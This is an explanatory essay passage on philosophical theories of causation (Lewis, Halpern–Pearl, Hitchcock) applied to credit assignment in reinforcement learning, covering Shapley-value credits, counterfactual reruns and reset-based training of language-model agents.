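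Paul's original test counts events that hasten an effect as causes, but not events that delay it. Lewis saw no reason to treat them differently and preferred to count both, and Paul agreed. If a wrong step delays the robot's arrival until step 12, the wrong step is a cause of the reward on Lewis's view, because the reward would have come earlier without it. The discounted return gives the wrong step a credit of −0.018. Lewis suggested that we hesitate to call such events causes because they often prevent an earlier version of the effect while causing a later one, and we assume that an event can't do both.

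### Whether, when and how

Lewis then replaced dependence with influence and defined causation by chains of influence. One event influences another if a range of modest changes to the first would have changed whether, when or how the second happened. If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock or aimed at the bottle's neck, the bottle would have shattered differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. Likewise, the soldiers would have retreated if the major had ordered them to, but not if only the sergeant had.

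This gives a sensible result on the grid. Changing any step would change when the reward arrives, so all ten steps are causes of it. If the robot also flashes a light as it goes, the flashing doesn't influence the reward, so it isn't a cause.

However, defining causation as influence counts many events as causes that we normally wouldn't. Lewis's example is a man who eats dinner before taking poison. The full stomach slows the poison, so the dinner influences when he dies. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds an example from Jonathan Bennett, in which rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. Most people would say the rain caused the delay but not the fire.

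Lewis replied that we can ignore very small influences, just as we call a box empty when it contains a little dust. He also pointed out that influence comes in degrees. But on the grid, every influence is small. Suppose the robot pauses for two steps to let someone pass. This delays the reward by as much as a wrong step would. So if we measure influence by timing, the pause is as much a cause of the reward as any step towards the prize, even though the pause only delayed the robot.

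If we care only whether the reward comes, timing can't help us. Lewis considers such a case, from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way. She reads his brain, sees that he will do what she wants, and leaves him alone. If she had seen that he would do anything else, she would have taken control of his brain. No change to Jones's initial brain state would have changed what he did, but Lewis still finds a two-step chain of influence from one to the other. The initial state influences the situation just after the neuroscientist decides not to act. That situation influences what Jones does, because his brain could still change without her noticing.

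This works for a supervisor who checks once. If she kept checking until Jones had finished, she would correct any change, whenever it happened, and the grid robot effectively checks itself at every step. Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, argues that a counterexample from the philosopher Ned Hall is a better objection to Lewis's theory than one from Schaffer, because Hall's lacks even this stepwise influence.

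### Freezing everything else

Structural causal models offer another solution. We can describe the rocks with variables that are 1 if something happens and 0 if it doesn't. $ST$ and $BT$ say whether Suzy and Billy throw, $SH$ and $BH$ whether their rocks hit, and $BS$ whether the bottle shatters:

$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT \wedge \neg SH, \qquad BS = SH \vee BH$$

If we set $ST$ to 0, Billy's rock hits and the bottle still shatters. But Billy's rock never actually hit anything, so we also freeze $BH$ at its actual value of 0. The bottle then survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. For Billy, we set $BT$ to 0 and freeze $SH$ at its actual value of 1. The bottle still shatters, so his throw isn't a cause.

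According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Halpern and Pearl, Christopher Hitchcock, and James Woodward all treat late preemption in roughly this way. In Hitchcock's 2001 version, a route from cause to effect is active if the effect depends on the cause when we freeze all the variables that lie between them on other routes. One event causes another if an active route connects them. The model needs enough variables, because if it contained only the throws and the shattering, we would have nothing to freeze. A Markov decision process makes this easier because it already includes a state and an action for every step.

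On the grid, we can change one step and freeze the later actions, so that the robot repeats what it actually did. If it goes north at step 1 and then east nine times, it ends up next to the prize after ten steps. We have to assume that it then stops, because the actual episode has no eleventh action to copy, and the policy would reach the prize at step 12 if it took over again. Under this assumption, each of the ten steps is a cause of the reward, which seems right. But replaying the later actions exaggerated the effect of the key when the robot would have chosen a different door without it.

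### Actual causes in an agent's decisions

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) applies these ideas to agents that make decisions in sequence. One of its examples has the same structure as the grid. An assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water, and always does so unless the water already contains poison. He poisons it at the first chance, does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. If he had held back the first time, he would have poisoned the water the second time.

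Under the simplest test, the cause is a smallest set of actions that we could change to prevent the death. Here that set contains both the poisoning and the later decision to do nothing, so doing nothing counts as part of the cause. Halpern and Pearl's latest definition avoids this by keeping the second action fixed. The victim then lives if the assassin holds back the first time, so the poisoning alone is the cause.

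But freezing can also give the wrong answer. In another example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we freeze the fact that the wine is poisoned and move the antidote to the wine, the victim lives. Halpern and Pearl's definition therefore counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, although the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote.

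Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition starts with a smallest set of actions that we could change to prevent the outcome, and divides it in two. An action belongs to the cause if the agent choosing it would have had the same information in the imagined run as in the actual one. Otherwise, it belongs to the "contingency", the background we adjust for the test. By this definition, the first poisoning is the cause and the later inaction is the contingency. The bodyguard's action doesn't count as a cause, because changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim.

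Under this definition, every step in the grid example is a cause. With a limit of 20 steps, the robot would need six wrong steps to miss the prize. We can change any of the ten steps and add five more wrong ones. The robot would choose the first with the same information as before, so that step is the cause. The other five come after the robot has left its actual path, so they belong to the contingency.

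We then have to decide whether the contingency should lower the agent's responsibility. An earlier measure by Chockler and Halpern divides the number of the agent's actions in the cause by the number in the cause and contingency together. The poisoner gets a responsibility of 1/2, but would have got 1 if he had planned only one attempt. The grid robot's responsibility for its reward would be 1/6 with a limit of 20 steps and 1/2 with a limit of 12. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that agents shouldn't be able to reduce their responsibility by planning more attempts. They don't count the agent's own actions in the contingency, so the poisoner and the robot each get a responsibility of 1. This measure applies to the agent as a whole, so it doesn't show which of the robot's steps mattered most.

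They tested the definitions on a card game in which two teams of two bid for prizes, using 50 games for each of five hand sizes. In each game, they looked for the actions that had stopped one team from winning. With six cards per player, the team took 12 actions in a game. In at least half of these games, Halpern and Pearl's definition included two or more actions in the cause when they belonged in the contingency, and the simplest test did this with three or more. Correcting such errors could greatly change the players' responsibility. Even in a simple drawn game with five cards per player, 19 combinations of causes, alternative actions and contingencies would have led to a win.

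Triantafyllou and colleagues wanted to hold agents accountable for outcomes, not to make them learn faster. They assumed they knew the agents' policies and all the random inputs, and searched every alternative. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) replaces this exhaustive search with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones.

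### Does a detour cause the reward?

Lewis's theory can also count too many events as causes because it relies on chains. In Hall's best-known example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking allowed him to walk on. If causation always passes along a chain, the boulder caused him to walk on, even though he would have walked on more easily without it.

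The grid robot's own mistake can play the role of the boulder. Suppose the limit is twelve steps. After three steps east, the robot mistakenly goes north into a recess with walls on the other three sides. It steps back out, goes east seven more times and reaches the prize on the twelfth step. The step out depended on the step in, and the reward depended on the step out, because one more step of delay would have taken the robot over the limit. By Lewis's definition, the detour caused the reward, although the robot would have arrived two steps earlier without it.

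Lewis accepted conclusions like this. He described the general pattern as a contest in which Black makes a move, Red counters it effectively and wins. Black's move didn't help Red, but Lewis thought it was still a cause of Red's victory. He suspected people deny this because they confuse what such moves generally lead to with what happened on this occasion. He also pointed out that historians trace events back through chains of causes without asking whether the last event would have happened anyway.

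Hitchcock's active routes give a better answer for the hiker, because the boulder doesn't count as a cause of his survival. If we freeze the ducking and remove the boulder, he ducks for no reason and still walks on. The route through the ducking isn't active either, because without the boulder he doesn't duck and doesn't need to. But the method fails for the detour. If the robot goes east instead of entering the recess and we freeze its later actions, the step south that corrected its mistake now takes it off course, and it misses the prize. The detour therefore counts as a cause.

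Halpern has given conditions under which dependence does pass along a chain, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* applies them to neural networks. One set of conditions requires the middle event to lie on every path from the first event to the last, and the first event to be able to produce every possible version of the middle one. Stepping out of the recess fails this test, since the robot can reach the prize without entering the recess. The robot's position after step 4 passes, if we consider only the squares it could have reached with that step. The reward doesn't depend on that position, because the robot could still have reached the prize in time from any of those squares, so this chain gives the detour no credit. But if we required every chain to meet these conditions, chains would add nothing to simple dependence, and assassin A would no longer count as a cause.

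The table applies each test to an ordinary step east in the ten-step episode, with a limit of 20, and to the detour, with a limit of twelve:

| Test | Is the step east a cause? | Is the detour a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple dependence | No | No |
| Chains of dependence | No | Yes |
| Influence | Yes | Yes |
| Freezing the later actions | Yes | Yes |
| Triantafyllou and colleagues | Yes | No |

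Only the definition in the last row credits the useful step and not the mistake. Its smallest sets never include the detour, because changing any one of the other eleven steps could have lost the reward. Lewis's original chains credit the mistake but not the useful step.

### A cause that was a mistake

Causes can also make their effects less likely, as in Lewis's example of switching to an unreliable system that happens to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a doctor who operates on a patient to reduce a very high risk of a heart attack. The operation lowers the risk but still causes a heart attack.

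The original robot does something similar in 3% of its episodes, when it takes the key, tries door B and wins. Choosing door B with the key has an advantage of −0.48, yet in these episodes the robot gets the prize by going to door B. Opening that door depends on going there, and the prize depends on opening it, because the robot gets only one try.

In the same episode, taking the key has an advantage of +0.24 but didn't cause the prize, since the robot would have tried door B anyway. Taking the key is like Billy's throw, which also made the effect more likely without causing it. Lewis's definition for chancy worlds wrongly counts Billy's throw as a cause, a problem he never solved. His theory of influence assumes that nothing happens by chance. So both advantages in this episode have the opposite sign from what the causal verdicts would suggest.

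We have to say that going to door B caused the prize, because otherwise we can't explain how the robot got it. Crediting a success to a bad choice may seem odd enough to count against the theory, but what produced the prize is a separate question from whether the robot chose well. The robot also probably didn't need door B to win. By the bounds on the probability of necessity, there is at most a one-in-three chance that door A, the better choice, would have failed in that episode.

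The case against using these verdicts for training is stronger. Suppose a learner gives a door a credit of 1 whenever opening it causes a prize, and 0 otherwise. Over many tries with the key, door A averages 0.9 and door B averages 0.3. The learner will come to prefer door A, but these averages are the action-values, which it could have estimated without determining what caused the prize. If it looks only at episodes that end in a prize, the verdicts don't help it choose between the doors, because whichever door the robot opened gets a credit of 1.

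## How should credit be divided among decisions that worked together?

The deterministic robot took the key, went to door A and won a prize worth 1. If it had made either decision differently, it would have won nothing. By the dependence test, each decision gets credit for the whole prize, so the credits add up to 2.

Redundant decisions cause the opposite problem. Suppose a hatch opens if the robot has pressed at least one of two buttons, and the robot presses both. If it had skipped either button, the other would still have opened the hatch. Neither press passes the test, so the credits add up to zero, although the two presses together won the prize.

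Both errors come from changing only one decision at a time:

| What we change | Loss if both decisions are needed | Loss if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | 1 | 0 |
| Both decisions | 1 | 1 |

### Averaging over orders

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. To apply it to decisions, we replace them one at a time in random order. A decision's credit is the extra loss from replacing it, averaged over all possible orders.

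With the key and the door, replacing either decision first loses the whole prize, and then replacing the other loses nothing more. Each decision is replaced first half the time, so each gets 1/2. With the buttons, the first replacement loses nothing and the second loses the whole prize. Each press is replaced second half the time, so each also gets 1/2. In both cases the credits now add up to the reward.

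For $T$ decisions, let $f(Z)$ be the loss from replacing all the decisions in a set $Z$. The Shapley value of decision $t$ is

$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z \not\ni t} \frac{|Z|!\,(T - |Z| - 1)!}{T!}\,\big[f(Z \cup \{t\}) - f(Z)\big].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the decisions in $Z$ come before $t$ in a random order. The credits always add up to the loss from replacing all the decisions. Interchangeable decisions get equal credit, and a decision that never makes a difference gets none. Li, Lee and Bareinboim, in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, describe this as the only division with these three properties, but uniqueness also requires a fourth, additivity. If a task gives two rewards, the credits for the total must be the sum of the credits for each.

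The Shapley value also gives a sensible answer for the grid robot, which could have recovered from any single wrong step. With a limit of 20 steps, it would have missed the prize only after six wrong ones. If we replace its ten steps with wrong ones, one at a time in random order, the whole loss comes at the sixth replacement. Each step is equally likely to be the sixth, so each gets 1/10 of the credit.

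However, the Shapley value gives each decision a credit of 1/2 whether the two decisions are both needed or either one is enough. Someone simplifying the robot's program can safely delete one of the button presses, but not the key or the door. It would help to also report the loss from changing each decision alone, which is 1 for the key and 0 for a button.

Some methods are called Shapley methods but compute something simpler. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) starts with the Shapley value for teams of a planner and several workers, but then credits each worker with the actual result minus the result when that worker's part is masked out. This is a difference reward, so two workers who did the same job would both get zero.

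### Ranking groups of decisions

Levin and Chockler had earlier ranked groups of decisions that work together, without dividing the credit within a group. They run a trained policy many times and make the agent repeat its previous action in randomly chosen states. In one batch of runs, they override the policy in most states and, when the agent succeeds, record the states where it kept its own decisions. In another batch, they override the policy in only a few states and, when the agent fails, record those states.

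Levin and Chockler then score the states in each recorded set with a formula adapted from text search, where it finds the words that distinguish one document from others. A state gets a large score if keeping the agent's policy there went with high reward or overriding it went with failure, and a smaller score if it turns up in nearly every set. They use principal component analysis to group states whose scores rise and fall together. Finally, they let the agent use its own policy in only one group at a time and rank the groups by the reward it gets.

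In the Atari game Bowling, all three versions of the method recovered most of the original reward with far fewer states than fault localisation needed. Ranking states by how often the agent visits them required even fewer, as expected, because a few common states account for most of an agent's actions. Levin and Chockler therefore also measured the share of actions that came from the agent's own policy. On this measure, one version performed about as well as the ranking by visits, needing a smaller share to reach 80% of the reward but a larger share to reach 95%.

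In Krull, another Atari game, one version of the clustering beat every other method on the same measure. Levin and Chockler infer that some states in Krull matter little individually but a lot together. But clustering worked best in these two games. In many others, it beat either fault localisation or the ranking by visits, but not both, and Levin and Chockler recommend trying several methods.

Measuring what a group of decisions achieves by itself keeps some of the information that the Shapley value loses. The key and door decisions would win the prize only as a pair, whereas either button press would win it alone. But a ranking of groups doesn't determine how much credit each decision should get, and a training algorithm needs a number for every step.

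### From explaining events to crediting actions

Li and colleagues take their framework from *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025), which starts from Lewis's view that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. In one example, rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass, and neither passes the dependence test because the other alone would have wet it. Lee and colleagues conclude that we sometimes have to change several variables at once to find the causes of an event. They call the resulting change in the outcome the natural total effect of that set of variables.

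Here, "natural" means that the variables' alternative values are drawn from how things normally go, rather than picked by an analyst. Everything else about the actual case stays the same, including how chance events turned out. Shapley's formula then divides the total effect among the individual variables.

Comparing each cause with what is normally there gives unusual causes more credit. Suppose a fire needs both lightning, which has a 1% chance of striking, and oxygen, which is present 99% of the time. The dependence test gives the same result for both. But if we replace the oxygen with whatever is normally there, we nearly always get oxygen again and the fire still burns. The lightning therefore gets a credit of about 0.985 and the oxygen about 0.005.

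Lee and colleagues show that if there is only one possible cause, and it either happens or doesn't, its credit is the probability of the alternative times the probability of necessity. The credit therefore depends on our assumptions about how luck carries over to the alternative. They also prove that when every variable has two values, observational records alone put no limits on the credits beyond those that hold for any data.

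*The Counterfactual-Shapley Value* (2022) had already used a similar idea to explain changes in the metrics of large computer systems. Like Lee and colleagues, it distinguishes an input's average effect from its part in a single outcome. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a program that recognizes coloured digits. All the zeros in their data are white, so hue can't affect how the program reads them. A Shapley value based on average effects still gave hue some credit, but the range for the counterfactual version always included a credit of zero.

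### Simulating a different episode

Li and colleagues treat each action in an episode as one member of the group. The loss from replacing a set of actions $Z$ is

$$f(Z) = Y - \mathbb{E}[Y_Z \mid \tau],$$

where $\tau$ is the actual episode, $Y$ is its return, and $Y_Z$ is the return of a simulated episode with those actions replaced. At each step, the simulation chooses an action as follows:

- If the step is in $Z$, it draws an action from a baseline policy.
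- If the step isn't in $Z$ and the state is the same as in the actual episode, it repeats the actual action.
- If the step isn't in $Z$ but the state is different, it draws an action from the agent's policy.

Under the independence assumption from earlier, the simulation also reuses the actual next state and reward when the state and action match the actual ones, and draws new ones otherwise. The simulated episode can diverge from the actual one and later rejoin it, after which the simulation resumes reusing the actual next states and rewards.

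For example, in the original robot's most common winning episode, it takes the key and wins through door A. We use the robot's own policy as the baseline, as Li and colleagues do in training.

| Decisions replaced | Expected return of the simulated episode | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Key | $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.65$ | 0.35 |
| Door | $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.86$ | 0.14 |
| Both | $0.5 \times 0.86 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.58$ | 0.42 |

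If we replace the key decision first, it costs 0.35. If we replace it second, it costs a further $0.42 - 0.14 = 0.28$. Its credit is the average, 0.315. The door decision gets the average of 0.14 and 0.07, which is 0.105. The same calculation for all six possible episodes gives:

| Episode | Probability | Key decision | Door decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K, door A, prize | 0.36 | +0.315 | +0.105 | +0.42 |
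| K, door A, nothing | 0.04 | −0.135 | −0.045 | −0.18 |
| K, door B, prize | 0.03 | +0.33 | +0.06 | +0.39 |
| K, door B, nothing | 0.07 | +0.03 | −0.54 | −0.51 |
| N, door B, prize | 0.15 | +0.11 | 0 | +0.11 |
| N, door B, nothing | 0.35 | −0.39 | 0 | −0.39 |

Unlike the advantage, these credits depend on how the episode ended. When the robot takes the key, goes to door B and finds nothing, nearly all the blame falls on the choice of door. But taking the key gets its highest credit in the third row, even though the robot won through door B, which it would have tried without the key. This happens because the simulation redraws the luck at door B.

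An episode with 100 actions has about $10^{30}$ sets of actions, far too many to simulate. Li and colleagues therefore sample sets at random, favouring very small and very large ones because these have the most weight in the formula. Each simulated episode helps estimate the credit of every action at once, so the computation per sample grows only in proportion to the episode's length.

### Four criteria

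Li and colleagues argue that causal credit should meet four criteria:

1. **Admissibility.** An action that didn't affect the outcome gets no credit.
2. **Power.** An action that did affect the outcome gets some credit, positive or negative.
3. **Normality.** An action gets more credit if the baseline would probably have done something else that led to a worse result.
4. **Effect scaling.** With the same baseline, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

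They say that their credits meet all four and that none of the earlier methods they examined does. But the claim about power is too strong. Suppose the robot sets two switches and gets a reward of 1 if they match. Its policy sets both up and the baseline sets both down, so both earn the reward. Changing either switch alone loses the reward, so both decisions pass the dependence test. But replacing the first decision, whichever it is, lowers the reward by 1, and replacing the other raises it by 1, so each decision gets a credit of zero.

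Li and colleagues prove that at least one term in the sum isn't zero, but they overlook this kind of cancellation, in which other terms offset it. Lee and colleagues more carefully prove only that such cases are vanishingly rare among all possible models. Exact cancellation may be less rare in games and puzzles, where rewards are often round numbers. Lee and colleagues also suggest reporting the variance of an action's contributions along with the average. For each switch, the average is 0, but the variance of 1 shows that the decision mattered.

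### Does the new credit change what the agent learns?

Li and colleagues replace the environment's rewards with these credits to make learning less noisy without changing which policy is best. They leave the rest of the task the same and train the agent with a version of PPO, a standard method for adjusting a policy directly.

The credits in an episode add up to $Y - Y'$, where $Y'$ is the return of a simulated episode in which the baseline makes every decision. If the baseline stays fixed, the average of $Y'$ is a constant, so the policy with the highest average credit also has the highest average return. The baseline has to stay fixed because if each policy serves as its own baseline, the credits average to zero for every policy, however good or bad.

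Li and colleagues also state a lemma about the updates themselves:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \phi_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[Y \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in the policy's parameters that makes action $a_t$ more likely. The left side gives each action only its own credit, while the right side gives every action the whole return, as in the simplest form of REINFORCE. If the two averages are equal, the new credit changes the noise in learning but not the direction in which the policy moves on average.

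The proof doesn't quite establish this. It shows that the averages are equal if every action gets the episode's *total* credit, whereas the lemma gives each action its own. This changes the robot's credits. Taking the key has an average credit of 0.24, which equals its advantage, but door A averages 0.09 and door B −0.36, only three quarters of their advantages of 0.12 and −0.48. This is because, in half of the orders, we replace the key decision before the door decision. In those orders, the simulated robot has the key only half the time, and without it the actual choice of door makes no difference.

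The same reasoning applies to any Markov decision process when the agent's own policy is the baseline. An action's average credit is its advantage, discounted back to the start of the episode, times a positive factor of at most 1. This factor is the average chance that the simulated episode is in the same state as the actual episode when that decision comes up, and it is the same for every action in a given state at a given step.

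Better-than-average actions therefore still become more likely, and an optimal policy stays optimal. So Li and colleagues seem right that their credits preserve the target, at least when the agent can adjust its choices in each state separately. But the credits change how fast the agent learns some decisions relative to others. If a neural network has to make trade-offs between states, the credits might also change those trade-offs.

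### Tests on small tasks

Li and colleagues compared their method with PPO, REINFORCE and eight credit assignment methods, including hindsight credit assignment, counterfactual credit assignment and COCOA. They counted a run as successful if, for 200 episodes in a row, the agent chose the best action with probability above 0.9 in every state where the choice mattered. All their tasks had few enough states to list.

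In SkillLuck, the agent makes 100 decisions, but at most two matter. The first decision leads to a skill branch or a luck branch. On the skill branch, the last action earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. On the luck branch, a coin flip decides the reward early on, whatever the agent does. An agent that learns the right last action earns about twice as much reward, on average, on the skill branch as on the luck branch.

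Li and colleagues ran each method 50 times, with up to 3,000 episodes per run. Without added noise, several of the other methods did as well as theirs or better. They attribute this to using only one simulated episode for each real one. They also tested the methods after adding noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward. Over 100 steps, this noise gives the return a standard deviation of about 29, while the two branches differ by less than half a point. With the noise, their method succeeded more often than any of the others, and both PPO and REINFORCE failed.

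Li and colleagues explain that the same noise appears in the real and simulated episodes and so cancels out. Under their rule, however, this happens only where the two episodes agree. If the simulation changes the first action and reaches the other branch, it draws new noise for all the later rewards. Their method's advantage over others probably comes mostly from the 98 or so actions that don't matter, since changing one of them affects the noise at only one step.

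They also say that their credits distinguish skill from luck, but this seems true only on average. One example is a two-step version of the task in which the agent chooses at random and the coin flip comes at the end. A win on the skill branch gives 0.125 to the choice of branch and 0.375 to the last action. A win on the luck branch gives each action about 0.19, because the simulation flips the coin again if it changes the last action. The credits for lucky wins and unlucky losses cancel out over many episodes, but in a single lucky win the agent gets credit for an action that made no difference to its chances.

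The clearest results come from a simpler task with 100 steps, where only the first action matters and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Over 1,000 runs, the paper's method always succeeded, compared with about 58% for REINFORCE and 5% for PPO.

The Combinatorial Lock tests delay instead. The agent must choose correctly at every step of a chain to earn a reward of 1 at the end. At any step it can take a shortcut, which ends the episode with an immediate reward worth slightly less than half as much. Li and colleagues tried chains of 5 to 25 steps, with 20 runs per length and up to 10,000 episodes per run. They gave every method one perfect episode to learn from, so the test measured how well each method could use a known success without having to find one first.

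The paper's method was the only one that kept working beyond 10 steps, and it needed roughly the same number of episodes regardless of length. Every other method had collapsed by 15 steps. The paper's method succeeded only with a memory that replays the episodes whose actions had the largest credits. Without this memory, failed episodes overwhelmed the one good example. PPO failed even with a replay memory.

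Even the full method got worse on the longest chains. If the simulation replaces many actions at random, it almost never completes the chain. With 25 coin flips, for example, it would succeed about once in 34 million attempts. Most simulated episodes therefore receive no reward, which makes the credits noisy.

The method also requires extra simulation. In SkillLuck, it ran one simulated episode for each real one, which doubled the work per real episode, but it needed at most a quarter as many real episodes. In the Lock, it ran 16 simulated episodes for each real one. It still learned from fewer real episodes, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it didn't need less simulation overall.

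*SSVPO* applies the idea to much larger systems. It uses a sequential form of the Shapley value to train language models on mathematical problems, and estimates each reasoning step's contribution by putting the steps in different orders.

For another small task, called DoorKey, Li and colleagues calculated the credits for one perfect episode without training an agent. In the episode, the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal in 13 steps on a five-by-five grid. With random actions as the baseline, the steps shared the credit almost equally because nearly every one was necessary, as with the robot's key and door. The credit tapered off after the agent unlocked the door, because a random agent close to the goal may reach it by chance.

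A second baseline heads straight for the goal and ignores walls. It already does the right thing once the door is open, so the steps after that got almost no credit. The credit went instead, in equal shares, to picking up the key, opening the door, and the moves in the first room that the baseline would have got wrong. Under the first baseline, the last few steps of the same episode had received a substantial share of the credit.

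## Can the comparison be made by running the episode again?

If we can return an environment to an earlier state, we can make a different decision and see what happens, rather than estimate what would have happened.

We can restore the state, take another action and draw new random numbers for everything that follows. The average result over many reruns estimates the action-value of that action. We can also reuse the random numbers from the original episode instead of drawing new ones. An easier substitute is to train a model to predict outcomes and use its prediction for the other action, without rerunning the episode.

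The lamp machine and the coin machine, whose button does nothing, show how these differ. Suppose the robot presses and wins on both, and that the coin machine flips its coin only after the decision. We go back to just before the press, when the lamp is already lit, and make the robot hold back:

| Method | Lamp machine | Coin machine |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the state, fresh luck | Always loses | Wins half the time |
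| Restore the state, same random numbers | Always loses | Always wins |
| Model trained on the robot's records | Predicts a half chance | Predicts a half chance |

A model learned from either machine's records would be the same, because the records are identical. Restoring the state also restores the lamp's colour, which the robot can't see. But if the rerun uses new random numbers, the coin is tossed again, so a single rerun on the coin machine may lose and make the press look like the cause of the win. Only reruns with the original random numbers give Lewis's answer on both machines. Reruns with new random numbers show what an action tends to do from a given state, and a learned model predicts this as well as its data allow.

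### Common random numbers

Sharing luck can also make an average effect much cheaper to estimate. Take the earlier action that succeeds with probability 0.6 and its alternative that succeeds with probability 0.5. We run both and subtract one result from the other:

| Luck | Only the action succeeds | Same result | Only the alternative succeeds | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
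| Shared, helping both | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Shared, with opposite effects | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.89 |

The average difference is 0.1 in every row. To have a 95% chance of seeing that the action is better, we need about 140 comparisons if the two runs use independent random draws. We need only 29 if they share draws that help both, because any unequal pair then favours the action. If draws that help one run hurt the other, sharing them means we need more comparisons than with independent draws.

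People who run simulations call this technique common random numbers, and Glasserman and Yao published guidelines for it in 1992. Ng and Jordan used it in *PEGASUS* (2000) to search for good policies, including one for riding a simulated bicycle. They drew lists of random numbers in advance and ran every candidate policy on the same lists. A policy's score was then the same on every evaluation, so they could use ordinary optimization methods to improve the policy.

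Ng and Jordan needed a simulator that takes its random numbers as input, and they noted that being able to reset a physical system isn't enough. They added that the choice of coupling can affect how well the method works.

### Restarting a line of reasoning

A language model's reasoning is easy to restart partway through, because we can give the model its own text up to that point and let it continue. Most training methods don't do this. Other methods are usually compared with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question, scores each by its reward relative to the group's average, and gives every token in an answer the same score.

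Zhang surveyed 69 papers on credit assignment for language models published from January 2024 to July 2026, and lists GRPO as the baseline for 55. Going by the survey's descriptions, only about eight of its 56 core methods sample new continuations from partway through an episode. Two more are labeled "counterfactual".

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that restarts failed attempts partway through. The model writes its reasoning as a series of steps. The method picks a step in a failed attempt, keeps everything before it, and has the model write four new continuations. It scores these against one another and trains the model only on the new text. The random choices after the restart are new, so the scores reflect which continuations tend to work from that point, not why the original attempt failed.

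Picking the step at random did about as well as GRPO with the same number of attempts. Asking the model to find its own first mistake worked better. After training on 400 olympiad problems, this version had the best results on seven of ten benchmarks with one model and six of ten with another. On programming problems, it reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times faster.

The model was not especially good at finding its mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 judged that only about half of the restarts came at or before the first error. In those cases, at least one of the four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the error was still in the text.

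### Restoring files and tools

An agent that repairs software changes files as it works, so restarting it from an earlier decision also requires restoring those files. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this for up to four decisions per episode in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*. For each decision, they restore the files, make the agent take a different action and let it finish with new random draws. The decision's credit is the original reward minus the new one.

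They trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on 500 real software issues. It solved 41.7%, compared with 36.7% for GRPO given the same training time on the same hardware. To check whether the benefit came only from finding better attempts, they also ran a control that replaced the original attempt with a rerun whenever the rerun did better, and then trained with GRPO. With a smaller budget, the credit method solved 36.2%, the control 34.4% and plain GRPO 33.3%, so the credit does seem to help beyond the extra search.

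This credit isn't quite the advantage, because the alternative has to differ from the original action. For the robot's key, it would average 0.48 instead of 0.24. In general, if the alternatives come up in the policy's own proportions, the average credit is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Adv}_\pi(s,a)}{1 - \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The sign is right, but actions the agent already favours get disproportionately large credits.

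Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, avoid this by sampling the alternative without looking at the action the agent took. They prove that making the comparison depend on that action can distort the direction of learning. Their agent answers questions by searching, reading and checking passages, and gets a reward only if both its answer and its list of supporting passages are right.

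They also rerun *both* choices from the restored state. The comparison therefore doesn't use the original result, and it measures what the action tends to do. This holds even if the two reruns share random numbers, because those numbers don't come from the original episode.

To save computation, a model predicts the credit $d$ of every decision, and the method reruns each decision only with some known probability $q$. If a rerun gives a difference $D$, the credit becomes

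$$d + \frac{D - d}{q}.$$

Suppose taking the key has an advantage of 0.24, the model predicts 0.1, and we rerun one decision in four. Three quarters of the time, the credit stays at 0.1. In the remaining quarter it averages $0.1 + 4 \times 0.14 = 0.66$, so the overall average is 0.24, which equals the advantage. But individual corrections can be large. A rerun in which only the chosen action wins gives a credit of 3.7.

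On two sets of questions that require several linked facts, Meng and colleagues' method answered 56.7% and 36.8% fully correctly. A method with the same access to reruns but without this correction answered 52.5% and 33.0% fully correctly. The gain built up over many updates. When they compared single updates based on identical reruns, they could not detect a difference between their method and an alternative way of using those reruns.

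### Asking a model instead

*TRACER* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit with a learned outcome model. Its agent answers business questions at a large e-commerce company by calling tools such as database searches. The tools' outputs pile up until they have to be shortened, and a separate policy determines how much of each to keep. If it discards something the agent needs later, the agent has to call the tool again.

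A small neural network predicts how often the agent will repeat each call, how much text the session will use and whether the answer will be right. To credit one decision about how much of an output to keep, the method compares the network's predictions for the chosen amount and for the full output, leaving the other outputs unchanged. The credit is the value of using less text minus the predicted harm from shortening the output.

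On 40 new questions, the trained policy used 29% to 46% less text than keeping everything, with similar or better success. On episodes the network hadn't seen, its predictions of the number of repeated calls had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual numbers. But a model can predict what happened well and still be wrong about actions the agent rarely takes, so Lin and colleagues also reran sessions with one output changed. They report that the measured consequences correlated with the predicted credits.

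### Same luck in a changed text

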